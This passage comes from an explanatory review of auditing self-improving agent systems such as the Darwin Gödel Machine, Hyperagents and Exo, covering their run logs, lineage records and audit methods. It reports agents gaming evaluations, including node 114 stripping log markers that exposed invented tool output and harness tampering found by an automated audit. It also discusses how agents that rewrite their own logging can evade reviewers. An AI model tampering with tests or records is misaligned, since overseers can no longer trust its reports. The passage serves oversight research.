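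Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several remedies:

| Remedy | Cases | Unsafe without it | Unsafe with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore all archived programs with the current tests | 48 histories | 22 | 0 |
| Recheck a program before running it | 72 histories | 22 | 0 |
| Return to the original correct program when every candidate fails | 14 failures | 14 | 0 |
| Edit the original program instead of the failed one | 42 failures | 14 | 1 |

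Rechecking only the program chosen for editing did not help, and 22 of the 72 histories still ended with an unsafe program in use. The program chosen for editing and the program chosen to run need separate checks. Editing the original program helped weaker editing models most, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all the failures from either starting point.

Even the best remedies depend on the tests. Three of the 48 histories with rescored archives were still unsafe on independently built tests that combined events in new ways.

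Across 288 histories in the main study, editing for efficiency with weaker early tests cut running costs by 60.9% on average, but only 193 of the final programs were correct. Full testing from the start cut costs by 43.4% and left all 288 programs correct. Someone comparing costs alone would choose the worse method. The savings don't include the cost of testing, which can exceed them if a program runs only a few times.

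The result of 22 in 48 histories measures how long a failure can persist after a deliberate change to the rules, not how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The researchers also built the tasks and started from programs known to be correct. In a separate test with published airline and retail dialogues, six generations of editing did not make unauthorised actions more common.

Each score in an archive records how a program did on one version of the tests. Unless the archive also records the version, a reader can't tell whether a high score came from tests that have since changed.

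### Cases that nobody noticed

Sakana AI argues that the DGM's traceable lineage allowed its researchers to catch undesirable behaviour quickly. The saved code was essential for explaining node 114's score. But a lineage doesn't automatically flag problems, so someone first has to decide which of the many diffs to read.

The cases people noticed tend to have extreme scores, such as an accuracy of over 1000%, the maximum of 2.0, and 100 on every measure. A hack that raised an agent from 40% to 44% would attract much less attention. METR acknowledges it may have missed some instances in its own tests. Zeng and colleagues' work on scoring quirks is also concerning, since most of the gains they examined disappeared once they repaired the evaluations.

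*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search published run records for unnoticed cases. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of DGM iterations, 73.6% of Hyperagents iterations and 84.6% of ADAS iterations. The problems often persisted in the lineage of the best agent. By contrast, Sakana AI said its reviews found changes focused solely on improving coding ability.

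The audit's definition of "tampering" is much broader than reward hacking. It includes missing data, mislabelled sources and records that do not match what happened. An edit can count as tampering regardless of what the model intended or whether the score rose, so some findings may be ordinary bugs.

The auditing model also makes mistakes. Wang, Zhang and Shao tested it by planting harmful edits and similar harmless ones in real code changes. When it had to find the harmful edits itself, it caught 74.9% of them and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

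A real change may contain many harmless edits, and the auditor could wrongly flag any of them. If the error rates from the planted edits apply and each DGM change gives the auditor only one chance for a false alarm, the 63.1% figure implies that about 83% of iterations contain a real problem. With ten independent chances per change, it implies about 39%.

The audit is therefore a poor estimate of how common reward hacking is, but it is good evidence that these records contain problems beyond the published examples. For a better estimate, people could read a random sample of the diffs, including some that the model did not flag, and count the edits that raised a score without improving the agent.

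## When the improvement procedure is itself rewritten: Hyperagents

A DGM agent can rewrite its tools and workflow, but o1 chooses what to change next by reading the log of a failed task, and this step stays the same for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues designed Hyperagents to remove this limit. They published the system in March 2026 and revised the paper that November.

The DGM assumes that agents that are better at solving tasks are also better at editing themselves. This is plausible for coding, since self-editing is itself coding, but much less so in other domains. In the paper's example, an agent that learns to write better poetry doesn't become better at editing Python. A second program could improve the improvement procedure, but then the second program would be fixed, and improving it would take a third.

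### One editable program

A hyperagent is one codebase with two parts. The task agent solves tasks, and the meta agent edits the codebase, including its own code. The starting version is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one model call and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-sentence prompt to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left, and can look through the whole archive.

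An iteration works as in the DGM, but without a separate diagnosis step. The parent's meta agent reads whatever earlier results it chooses, decides what to change and makes the edit. The rule for choosing parents is similar to the DGM's, but the midpoint of its S-shaped curve is the average score of the three best agents so far instead of a fixed 50%. For an agent that scores 30%, the curve gives a factor of 0.5 when the top three also average 30%, and about 0.05 when they average 60%.

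| Agents can rewrite | Fixed in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The evaluator |
| Tools and output parsing | The task data |
| Memory and logging | The language model |
| Error handling and control flow | The number of iterations |
| The number and order of model calls | The rule for choosing parents |

An agent can therefore make many model calls where its parent made one, up to a time limit. Zhang and colleagues compare methods over equal numbers of iterations, not equal amounts of computation, so some of the gains below may come from agents that use more computation per iteration.

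### Results in coding, paper review and robotics

The researchers ran each method five times, so these results say more about the search methods than the DGM's single-run ablations do.

On Polyglot, Hyperagents did about as well as the DGM. Over 80 iterations, its median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The DGM's published run reached 38.0% and 30.7%, from a higher start on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fairly call the gains comparable, but the final agents were slightly weaker. The best of the five Hyperagents runs reached 38.0% on the search tasks, below the 40.7% average of the three DGM runs. Making the improvement procedure editable brought no visible advantage in coding, the domain where the DGM's assumption is most plausible.

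The next two domains test what happens when the tasks are less like self-editing. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The search uses a walking task, and the final test asks for a reward that makes the robot raise its torso as high as possible. Each run optimised both domains together for 100 iterations. The table gives median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets:

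| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

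With only five runs, each of the paper's intervals stretches from the lowest run to the highest. The worst Hyperagents run therefore beat the best run of the original DGM and of both reduced versions, in both domains. If two methods were equally good, all five runs of one would beat all five of the other only about once in 250 comparisons. This is strong evidence that both the archive and the editable meta agent matter in these domains.

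The size of the paper-review gain is easier to misread, because the starting agent scored zero for badly formatted answers. One agent in the run accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent that gave valid answers at random would score about 50%. Roughly 50 of the 71 points therefore come from answering in the required format, and about 20 from better judgement. In most runs of the weaker methods, even the best agent never gave a valid, correct answer on the test set.

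The scoring rules also penalized format errors unusually heavily during the search. An agent that failed the first small test in either domain received zeros for all remaining tasks in both, so a good reviewer that couldn't write a working reward function got almost no credit for its reviewing.

In robotics, the default reward function produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The customised DGM often got stuck at this behaviour. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that made the robot jump, a qualitative difference that isn't apparent from the small gap between 0.348 and 0.372. However, neither of Hyperagents' leads over the customised DGM is statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that an agent starting from a one-sentence prompt can develop an improvement procedure about as good as one that researchers adapted to these domains by hand.

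### Testing the meta agent on a new domain

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvement procedure had become better in general by moving evolved agents to a domain that the search that produced them had never used. The agents had to grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, with expert grades as the standard.

They froze a meta agent *M* and let it make up to *k* new task agents, starting from a task agent *A*. They measured its skill as

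$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

where 𝒜⁽ᵏ⁾ is the set of new agents. In practice, they picked the best agent on validation tasks and reported its gain on separate test tasks, which avoids the bias of taking the highest test score.

The researchers used the lineage tree to choose which agents to transfer. To compute an agent's growth score, they took each descendant's improvement over that agent, multiplied it by 0.6 for each generation of distance, and averaged the results. Suppose an agent has one child that scores 10 points higher, another that scores 5 points lower, and a grandchild that scores 20 points higher. Its growth score is (10 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.36) ÷ 3, or 3.4 points. The researchers took the agent with the highest growth score from each of five runs.

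The saved diffs then allowed a further test. By removing every edit to the meta agent from a lineage, the researchers could transfer the evolved task agent alone, and by removing the edits to the task agent, they could transfer the evolved meta agent alone. Each version had 50 iterations:

| Transferred part | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
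| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and its five results are consistent. Agents from the hand-customised DGM, tested in a similar way, gained at most 0.01. These results are the best evidence so far that a self-editing system improved how it makes improvements, because the meta agent was tested on a task it hadn't evolved on.

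What it had learned is less clear. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so any meta agent that noticed the problem could produce a large gain. The original meta agent has access to past results, but its prompt doesn't mention them. Perhaps the evolved meta agents were better mainly because they had learned to read those results before editing. Zhang and colleagues don't report adding that advice to the original prompt or giving the starting task agent a correct output format, two tests that would show how much more the evolved meta agents had learned.

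*Hyperagents* tests whether the advantage from transfer lasts when the meta agent can keep changing. After 200 iterations on grading, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610. The difference isn't significant, so although the transferred agents had a large head start, there is little evidence that they ended up better.

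In another run, the researchers combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader for this benchmark. The resulting agent graded 70 of the 100 test solutions correctly, three more than ProofAutoGrader. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes solutions that the search had used. The average grading error fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175.

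### Performance tracking

The paper's appendix shows several changes that agents made to the improvement procedure without being asked. One, a Python class called `PerformanceTracker`, adds each generation's number, domain, score and time to a file. It estimates the trend by subtracting the average of five earlier scores from the average of the latest five, and returns no trend until it has ten scores.

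The published account doesn't establish why an agent wrote the tracker. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a product of the search for better task performance, but they print no log or stated reason from the edit, no scores the tracker saved, and no later edit that relied on it. They say that tracking helps agents pursue promising changes and avoid unproductive ones, but the code alone shows only that agents could have used the tracker this way. One of its functions refers to a variable that the listing never defines, so the function would crash as printed, though the listing may be abridged.

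Even a working tracker could mislead an agent in a branching search. Five consecutive generations can have five different parents, so a falling average might mean only that the search has moved to weaker branches.

Another addition changes the meta agent's instructions based on how many iterations remain. The agent is told to make fundamental changes while more than five remain, then smaller and safer ones. The paper presents this as strategic planning, but in a 100-iteration run the advice would stay the same for roughly the first 95 iterations.

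### Persistent memory

There is better evidence that agents used their memory tool, because the paper prints some of its contents. The tool stores notes with timestamps in a file called `memory.json`. In one run, the notes followed a problem with paper review:

| Generation | Accuracy | Papers accepted | Agent's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | Too harsh |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | Best balance |
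| 66 | 52% | 94% | Extreme bias towards acceptance |

In the first note, the agent planned to combine generation 55's critical reasoning with generation 64's balance. About 20 minutes later, it recorded generation 66's results in a second note and wrote that generation 65's changes had overcorrected. Three minutes later, in a third note, it described a fix with explicit grounds for rejection, numerical thresholds, and a default of rejecting borderline papers. The target accuracy was 62–64%.

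A separate file, `IMPROVEMENTS.md`, gives more of the reasoning. The agent thought phrases such as "critical yet fair" had made the reviewer too lenient. These files document the repair unusually well, recording the bad result, the proposed cause and the new instructions. They do not explain why an agent built the memory tool.

Zhang and colleagues report that the notes informed generation 67, so later use is better documented for memory than for the tracker. But the researchers don't give generation 67's score, so it is unclear whether the repair worked. The meta agent could also have found the same figures in the saved evaluation results. Repeating the edit with and without the notes would show whether the notes changed what the meta agent did.

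Some of the agent's conclusions are better supported than others. Acceptances jumped from 53% to 94%, which is far too large a change to be chance, so the agent was right that the reviewer had become lenient. Its belief that generation 55 was the most accurate rests on a lead of only about two papers in 100 over generation 64. Its claim that particular phrases were to blame is plausible, but testing it would require changing only those phrases.

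### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made the rule for choosing parents editable. The initial rule chose parents at random. At each iteration, the most recently added agent chose the next parents using its own version of the rule.

In every run, agents soon replaced random choice with a version of a well-known method called upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus for agents that have few children:

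$$\text{priority}_i = \text{score}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

Here *nᵢ* is the number of agent *i*'s children, *N* is the total number of children, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. With *N* = 20 and *c* = 1, an agent without children gets a bonus of 1.74 and an agent with five gets 0.71. The model's training data very likely included this method, so its appearance in every run doesn't mean that the search discovered it from evidence. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and explored more when scores stopped varying.

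The median test score, averaged over paper review and robotics, was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule. None of the differences is significant. The experiment shows that agents can write sensible selection rules, but not that these rules beat a simple one designed by people.

An editable rule also makes the run harder to reconstruct than a DGM run, because a reader first has to find which version of the rule was active at each iteration. Mintlify's *Generate loop*, part of a third-party guide to the released code, lists a separate parent-selection log for this setting.

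### Notes by the agent and records by the outer loop

In the DGM's main run, researchers could treat most of the record as outside programs' description of the agent. A hyperagent adds its own account of the run, which later agents may read and act on. The two kinds of record can be in the same folders and contain similar numbers, but they support different conclusions.

According to Mintlify's *Experiment logs*, at the end of each generation the outer loop writes a `metadata.json` file that names the parent and lists earlier patches. Mintlify's *Evolution loop* adds that the file records whether the loop skipped evaluation because the code failed to load, and whether the new agent may become a parent. The run records therefore contain more about failed agents than the DGM's archive does.

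| Record | Source | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata.json` | Fixed outer loop | Establishing the parent and the earlier patches |
| `report.json` | Evaluation | Finding the measured score |
| `model_patch.diff` | The meta agent's edit | Seeing which code changed |
| Meta agent's chat history | The agent's session | Tracing what it read and did |
| `memory.json`, `IMPROVEMENTS.md` | The agent | Finding out what it believed and planned |

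The chat history may be unreliable because agents can rewrite their logging code. A patch is easier to check because a reader can apply it to the parent agent's code and run the result.

The notes on generation 64 show why the distinction matters. The agent recorded in `memory.json` that this generation accepted 53% of papers, but wrote in another summary that it rejected 53%. According to both notes, it correctly accepted 64% of the papers the conference had accepted, and according to the first, it also correctly rejected 58% of the others. With an accuracy of 61%, these rates imply that the conference had accepted half of the papers. The reviewer's acceptance rate must then have been 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 42%, or 53%, so the second summary is wrong.

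The numbering can also mislead readers. The agent labelled its repair "iteration 66 improvement", but Zhang and colleagues associate it with generation 67. A reader who took the label as the outer loop's generation number might credit the repair with generation 66's score of 52%, which is the result that prompted the repair.

Code that an agent writes to summarise evaluations can introduce errors too. One printed function is supposed to analyse recent evaluations, but it takes the last ten files from a list that Python doesn't necessarily sort by date. If the next agent received that summary as evidence, it could make an edit in response to an old failure.

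Even so, correcting or deleting an incorrect note afterwards would make the run's history less accurate. If an agent changed its prompt because it read that generation 64 rejected 53% of papers, the false figure helps explain the edit.

Other designs mix the two kinds of record more closely. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a system in which each entry in the evolution tree combines patches, evaluation logs and scores with "domain knowledge" that the agents wrote. Unless each field is labeled with its source, a later reader could mistake an agent's theory about a problem for a measured result.

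### Safety and the limits of the claim

Zhang and colleagues ran the generated code in containers, with limits on time, memory and computing power and no general access to outside networks. People oversaw the experiments. The released logs include prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures. The agents never had access to the final test tasks. The researchers note that withholding these tasks prevents direct leakage but doesn't stop agents from exploiting flaws in the training tasks.

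*Hyperagents* also warns that self-improving systems could change faster than people can inspect them, so today's precautions may not be enough for more capable agents. Another concern is that a paper-review agent, which learns to match past conference decisions, could reproduce any bias in them more consistently than human reviewers do.

The paper states that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, although its abstract refers to "self-accelerating progress". In the experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the evaluator stayed the same.

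The transfer results show that evolved meta agents were better improvers than the very simple one they started from. Acceleration is a stronger claim, since each improvement to the meta agent would have to make the next one easier or larger. To test for it, researchers could take the meta agents from generations 10, 50 and 90 of the same lineage and have each edit the same starting meta agent, with equal computing budgets. They could then measure how well the edited meta agents improve task agents in a new domain. If the later meta agents repeatedly produced better improvers, that would be direct evidence that the ability to improve meta agents was growing.

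## What has been published and what an audit would need

An outsider would need the code of the meta agents from generations 10, 50 and 90 of a Hyperagents run to compare them, and Zhang and colleagues released the patches that make this possible. For most earlier systems, the developers published their best programs and a few intermediate examples, so other people can use the results but can't fully check how the search reached them.

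### What outsiders can obtain

A dash in the table means no confirmed public release. For STOP, Gödel Agent and ADAS, the columns after "Source code" cover only what is printed in the papers and what later researchers have used, so the developers' repositories may contain more.

| System | Source code | Final programs | All versions | Parent links | Prompts | Full logs | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
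| STOP | Yes | Examples | – | From the order | Yes | – | Examples |
| Gödel Agent | Yes | Yes | Examples | From the order | Yes | – | Rates only |
| ADAS | Yes | Examples | Some | None exist | Yes | – | Some |
| SICA | Yes | – | Scores only | – | Yes | One trace | Scores only |
| DGM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | No | Many problems | – | – | Many problems | – | – |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

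Robeyns and colleagues released SICA's code, but the repository is too small to contain the full logs of the main run. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue page *Self-Improving Coding Agent* lists the repository's size as 713 KB. The run tested 16 versions on at least 100 tasks each, so even if the repository held only logs, it would have less than half a kilobyte per attempt. The logs could be stored elsewhere, as the DGM's are.

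Outsiders can check many of AlphaEvolve's answers but not the search that produced them. Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) covers 67 problems and, for many of them, includes a notebook with the prompt, the checking code, the initial program and the final programs. It does not include code for running AlphaEvolve. An earlier notebook, *Results of AlphaEvolve*, includes only the cases in which the system beat previous results, so readers can't use it to work out how often the system failed.

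Outsiders can also run AlphaEvolve as a paid service. In Google Cloud's introductory exercises, the service generates candidate programs and the customer's own computer tests them, so customers can save every candidate they test and its score. But the service picks the parents, and according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the scores go into its evolutionary database. A customer's own files could therefore contain every tested program and score without showing which parents each program came from.

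### Promise and release in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the DGM paper's reproducibility statement, Zhang and colleagues promised to release all code and full agent logs, including the complete lineage of self-modifications with diffs, prompts and configurations. They planned to remove access keys from the logs and leave out any component that grants elevated system access.

Zhang and colleagues released a repository containing the outer program, the starting agent and its logs, the prompts, and the code for both benchmarks. The README links to a Google Drive folder described as holding all the model output logs from the paper's experiments. The README doesn't mention diffs or configurations.

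Later research suggests that the folder holds most of the material promised in the paper. Rong He analyzed all 240 attempts from three SWE-bench runs, including those that produced no working agent, and Wang, Zhang and Shao audited the code changes. It is less clear whether every configuration is there. The README also gives no checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents), so a reader can't tell whether the owner has replaced a file since the first release.

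The Hyperagents logs come as a zip file split into several parts. The README's first command merges the parts into `unsplit_logs.zip`, but its second tries to open `unsplit_outputs.zip`, so the reader has to correct the name. The extracted files are easy to use. The reader can rebuild a generation's agent by applying the patches listed in its `metadata.json` in order. After every generation, `archive.jsonl` gains a line listing every agent in the archive at that point.

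### Four properties of a usable record

Having many files doesn't guarantee that an auditor can answer a particular question. Four properties matter most:

| Property | What it requires | A question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Failed and rejected attempts are in the record | How many edits did the run try for each one it kept? |
| Integrity | The agent cannot alter the record | Did the tests pass, or did the agent only write that they passed? |
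| Replay | An outsider can recreate each step from saved inputs and model replies | Did this version of the code really produce this edit? |
| Rerun without one change | An outsider can restart the run before an edit, leave it out and continue | Would the run have done as well without the edit? |

#### Completeness

An auditor can answer the question about rejected edits from the DGM's logs, which include the 39 attempts that the archive left out, but not from STOP's chain, which omits the losing candidates. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which describes how a language model improved the tools that connect other models to Rocq, a program for checking proofs, sets a good example. It lists every change the model proposed, along with the data used to test it, the results and the verdict.

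Some developers plan to publish less. The release plan in *AgentGA* (2026), a paper on a system for data-science competitions, includes lineage records and scores but not the full archive of intermediate files. A reader could draw the tree of versions but might be unable to compare the code of two intermediate ones.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a system whose evaluators evolve along with its agents. Each archive entry stores its parent, the transcript of the editing session and a cumulative diff. To see a single edit, a reader has to compare the agent's cumulative diff with its parent's. But the system keeps only the best-scoring submission from each session. In two entries that was the inherited code, so the diff is empty and only the transcript could show what the agent had tried. A complete record of this system must also link each score to the evaluator that produced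 it.

#### Integrity

An auditor who reads in a log that six tests passed needs to know which program wrote that line. In the DGM, the agent's own code writes part of the log, which is how node 114 removed the markers that revealed invented tool output.

An outer program can also overwrite part of the run record through no fault of the agent. In Hyperagents, if an editing session crashes or times out, the outer loop marks the parent as invalid in the parent's existing `metadata.json`. The file then no longer shows that the parent was eligible when the search chose it, so anyone recalculating the odds of each draw from the final files would get some of them wrong. Recording the later judgement as a new entry would avoid this.

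#### Replay

Replaying a run means recreating what happened from the saved model replies, while rerunning it means asking the model again, which usually gives a different history. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs for turning questions into database queries, and it comes with code for rerunning the whole search. According to the paper, a rerun should produce similar agents, but not necessarily the same ones, because the model's answers vary and a small difference in one iteration can grow in later ones.

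*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* similarly notes that readers can audit its search but can't reproduce it exactly, because a frontier model drives it. This limit applies to rerunning the search, but a developer who saves every model reply can still offer an exact replay. Few of the systems above make this easy, least of all Gödel Agent, which keeps its edits in memory.

#### Rerunning without one change

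None of the seven systems comes with a ready-made way to rerun a search without one of its edits. Hyperagents comes closest, because its saved patches let an outsider restore the archive as it was before an edit and continue the search without it. This measures how much the edit affected the search, which can't be measured by removing the edit from the finished agent.

### Replay and forking from an event log

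Most agent programs write a log as a by-product of their work. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that instead calculates its entire current state from its log. The log is an append-only list of events, such as adding a fact, calling a tool or changing one of the agent's own rules.

Each event has a number, a type, a time, the component that produced it, its content and usually a link to the event that triggered it. An invented example, with most fields left out, shows how a change of rules might look:

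```
41  test.failed       triggered by 40
42  model.requested   triggered by 41
43  model.responded   triggered by 42
44  rule.changed      triggered by 43   "retry when own tests fail"
```

A reader can follow these links from the new rule back to the failed test. The links show which event set off each step in the program, but not which part of the prompt influenced the model. If event 42 sent the model ten old logs along with the failed test, the rule could have come from any of them.

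ActiveGraph replays a run by going through the events in order and rebuilding the state. When a component requests a model reply, ActiveGraph calculates a fingerprint of the entire request, including the prompt, the model's name and the available tools. If the fingerprint matches that of a saved request, ActiveGraph returns the saved reply without calling the model. In strict mode, it also runs each component again, compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference.

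A strict replay can expose code that depends on something outside the log. For example, a component that reads the computer's clock may behave normally during the original run and then produce a different event on replay. The system doesn't prevent such dependencies, so the fault appears only when someone runs the replay.

Forking uses the same saved replies. The system copies all events up to a chosen point, makes a change and continues with a separate log. In Nakajima's example, if a setting is changed at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new replies. To test the invented rule above, an auditor would fork after event 43, leave out event 44 and let the agent continue.

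After the fork, the model answers new prompts, and its answers vary. A lower score than the original run's may be due to the missing rule or to chance. A fair comparison needs several forks without the rule and several with it, all starting from the same event. Using the original run as the only comparison is especially risky if the auditor chose that run because it went well.

Nakajima demonstrates the log on a program that researches three companies. One run produces 671 events, including 103 model calls, and a second run produces an identical log because both use saved replies. Nakajima presents self-improvement as a possible use, but does not build or evaluate a self-improving agent or claim that the design improves an agent's performance.

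### A history the agent cannot edit

Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, describe an agent that can rewrite most of its own scaffold in the middle of a task. To stop it from erasing the evidence, they divide the software into two layers:

| Editable policy | Protected mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | Execution history |
| Rules for choosing what the model sees | Store of memory and other files, with old versions |
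| Use of memory | Credentials and access to the sandbox |
| Strategy for further self-improvement | Guardian that decides whether new code takes effect |

The history contains messages, tool calls, their results, and every request to replace the policy along with its outcome. Model messages carry their cost and token counts, including tokens the provider had cached. The agent can search all of this but cannot delete it. If *H*(*d*) is the history in stored data *d*, the rule is

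$$H(d_t) \preceq H(d_{t+1})$$

which means that the history at one step is always the beginning of the history at the next. When the agent requests new policy code, the guardian either activates it or leaves the current policy running. By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds, so an accepted edit may still make the agent worse. If it does, Exo can restore the old code and keep the record of the failed edit.

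In one run in an online game, the agent wrote a tool that carried out a series of attacks in one call. After it repeatedly failed to attack a target, it changed the tool to skip stalled targets and retreat earlier. A reader of this history can see the failures, the edit and the later use of the edited tool in order. The run had 16 such edits.

Krentsel and colleagues also compared Exo with a version that started with the same policy but couldn't edit itself. On 100 everyday computer tasks, repeated with three random seeds, both versions passed 96.9%, but self-editing cut the model cost per task from $0.359 to $0.141. This is good evidence that self-editing saved money on those tasks, but it doesn't show which edits were responsible.

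Krentsel and colleagues prove that no sequence of edits can remove history as long as every operation on the stored data goes through the protected layer, but they note that their development configuration doesn't enforce that condition. An auditor also has to trust the protected core, which is about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for the starting policy.

A protected history can also contain false statements. Exo's agent can edit its tools, so a faulty new tool could omit an error message, and the history would preserve the incomplete result. To know whether a test passed, an auditor needs a result from a program the agent cannot change.

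### Signed logs of self-modification

Exo's rules stop the agent, but not the people who run it, from rewriting history. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes a stronger record for advanced AI systems that modify themselves. It would be an append-only log, with cryptographic signatures, of every intermediate version of the system, every change the system makes to its training code, and every dataset it creates for its own use.

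Hatta's model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The paper doesn't specify a format, but a simple version could link each entry *eₜ* to all the earlier ones through a fingerprint:

$$h_t = \text{hash}(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

The operator would sign each new fingerprint and send it to outsiders. If the operator later changed entry 10, *h*₁₀ and every fingerprint after it would change, and the log would no longer match the outsiders' copies. If nobody outside had a copy, the operator could rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

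For a scaffold with a frozen model, a signed run log would be small, since each entry could hold a diff, the parent version's fingerprint, the score and the evaluator's version. If developers had to register each run in the log before it started, they could not quietly remove failed runs later. But a signature shows only that an entry has not changed since it was signed, so the log could still omit attempts or contain invented test results.

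Hatta also wants reproducibility to survive self-modification, so any training code a system writes for itself must produce results that others can reproduce. The paper calls this a research target because no existing design is known to achieve it.

### Limits on repeating a run

A replay needs only the saved replies, but a fork needs the original model. Forking the DGM's main run would require the same versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their vendors control access to them, and Hatta points out that a vendor can change or withdraw a remote model. A fork with a newer model might still be informative, but it would show how much the edit helps that model, not how much it contributed to the original run.

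Researchers can keep a copy of an open model, but it may still give different answers to the same prompt. Hatta describes work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which traced much of this variation to the number of requests a server processes together. With modified code, the model Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The modified code added about 61.5% overhead, which another team later reduced to about 34%.

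Identical outputs let an auditor verify a run without relying on saved replies. One fork without the edit is still not enough to measure the edit's effect, because omitting it changes the later prompts, and even a small change in a prompt can alter the course of the search. The auditor would have to repeat the comparison with different random seeds.

Those repeats would be expensive, even with forking. If each of the 80 iterations in the DGM's $22,000 run cost the same, running one fork from iteration 20 to the end would cost about $16,500, and five forks with an edit and five without it would cost $165,000. The same ten forks after iteration 70 would cost about $27,500, so forking saves the most on late edits and very little on the early ones that shaped the rest of the search. If final scores varied between forks with a standard deviation of four points, an experiment with ten forks could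 reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

### Limits on reading the logs

Even a complete record is of little use if nobody has time to read it. The DGM's main run produced 41 working agents and tested most of them on at least 60 tasks, leaving roughly 2,400 task logs. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person 200 hours, or five working weeks. Krentsel and colleagues report that Exo has handled around five million messages in real use. At ten seconds each, reading them would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

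A random sample can show whether a problem is common. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 2,400 logs and finds no invented test results, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3% of the logs contain them. But the sample has only a 4% chance of including any particular log. To find a single decisive event, the reviewer would do better to start with the diffs in the winning lineage, sudden jumps in score and any edit to the code that writes logs. A reviewer could feasibly read all 80 of the run's diffs, which would take 20 hours at 15 minutes each.

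### What automated review could add

Ordinary code can do some of the checks without a language model. It can apply each patch to its parent, recalculate the scores from individual task results, and confirm that every reported tool result has a matching tool call. It can also search later logs to find out whether a new feature ever ran. Such a check would have caught the Hyperagents summary that confused accepted papers with rejected ones.

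A language model can look for problems that are harder to define in advance, such as a proposal based on a misreading of a failure. Suppose four of a run's 80 edits are harmful. At the error rates that Wang, Zhang and Shao measured with planted edits, a model would flag three of the four and about five of the 76 harmless ones. A person would then read about eight edits instead of 80, but one harmful edit would probably not be among them.

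Automated review can't recover attempts that the run never saved, or measure what an edit contributed from the log alone. The agent's comments may also mislead the reviewing model. For example, a reviewer that trusted the comment in node 114's code could have accepted the removal of the markers as a formatting change.

In Vesper, a program that the reviewing agent flags cannot become a parent, so the search selects for programs that the reviewer does not flag. Some of these will be sound, but others will contain faults that the reviewer tends to miss. A low number of flags at the end of a run is therefore weak evidence that the programs are sound. An auditor could get better evidence from people, or from a different model, whose judgements were not used in the search.
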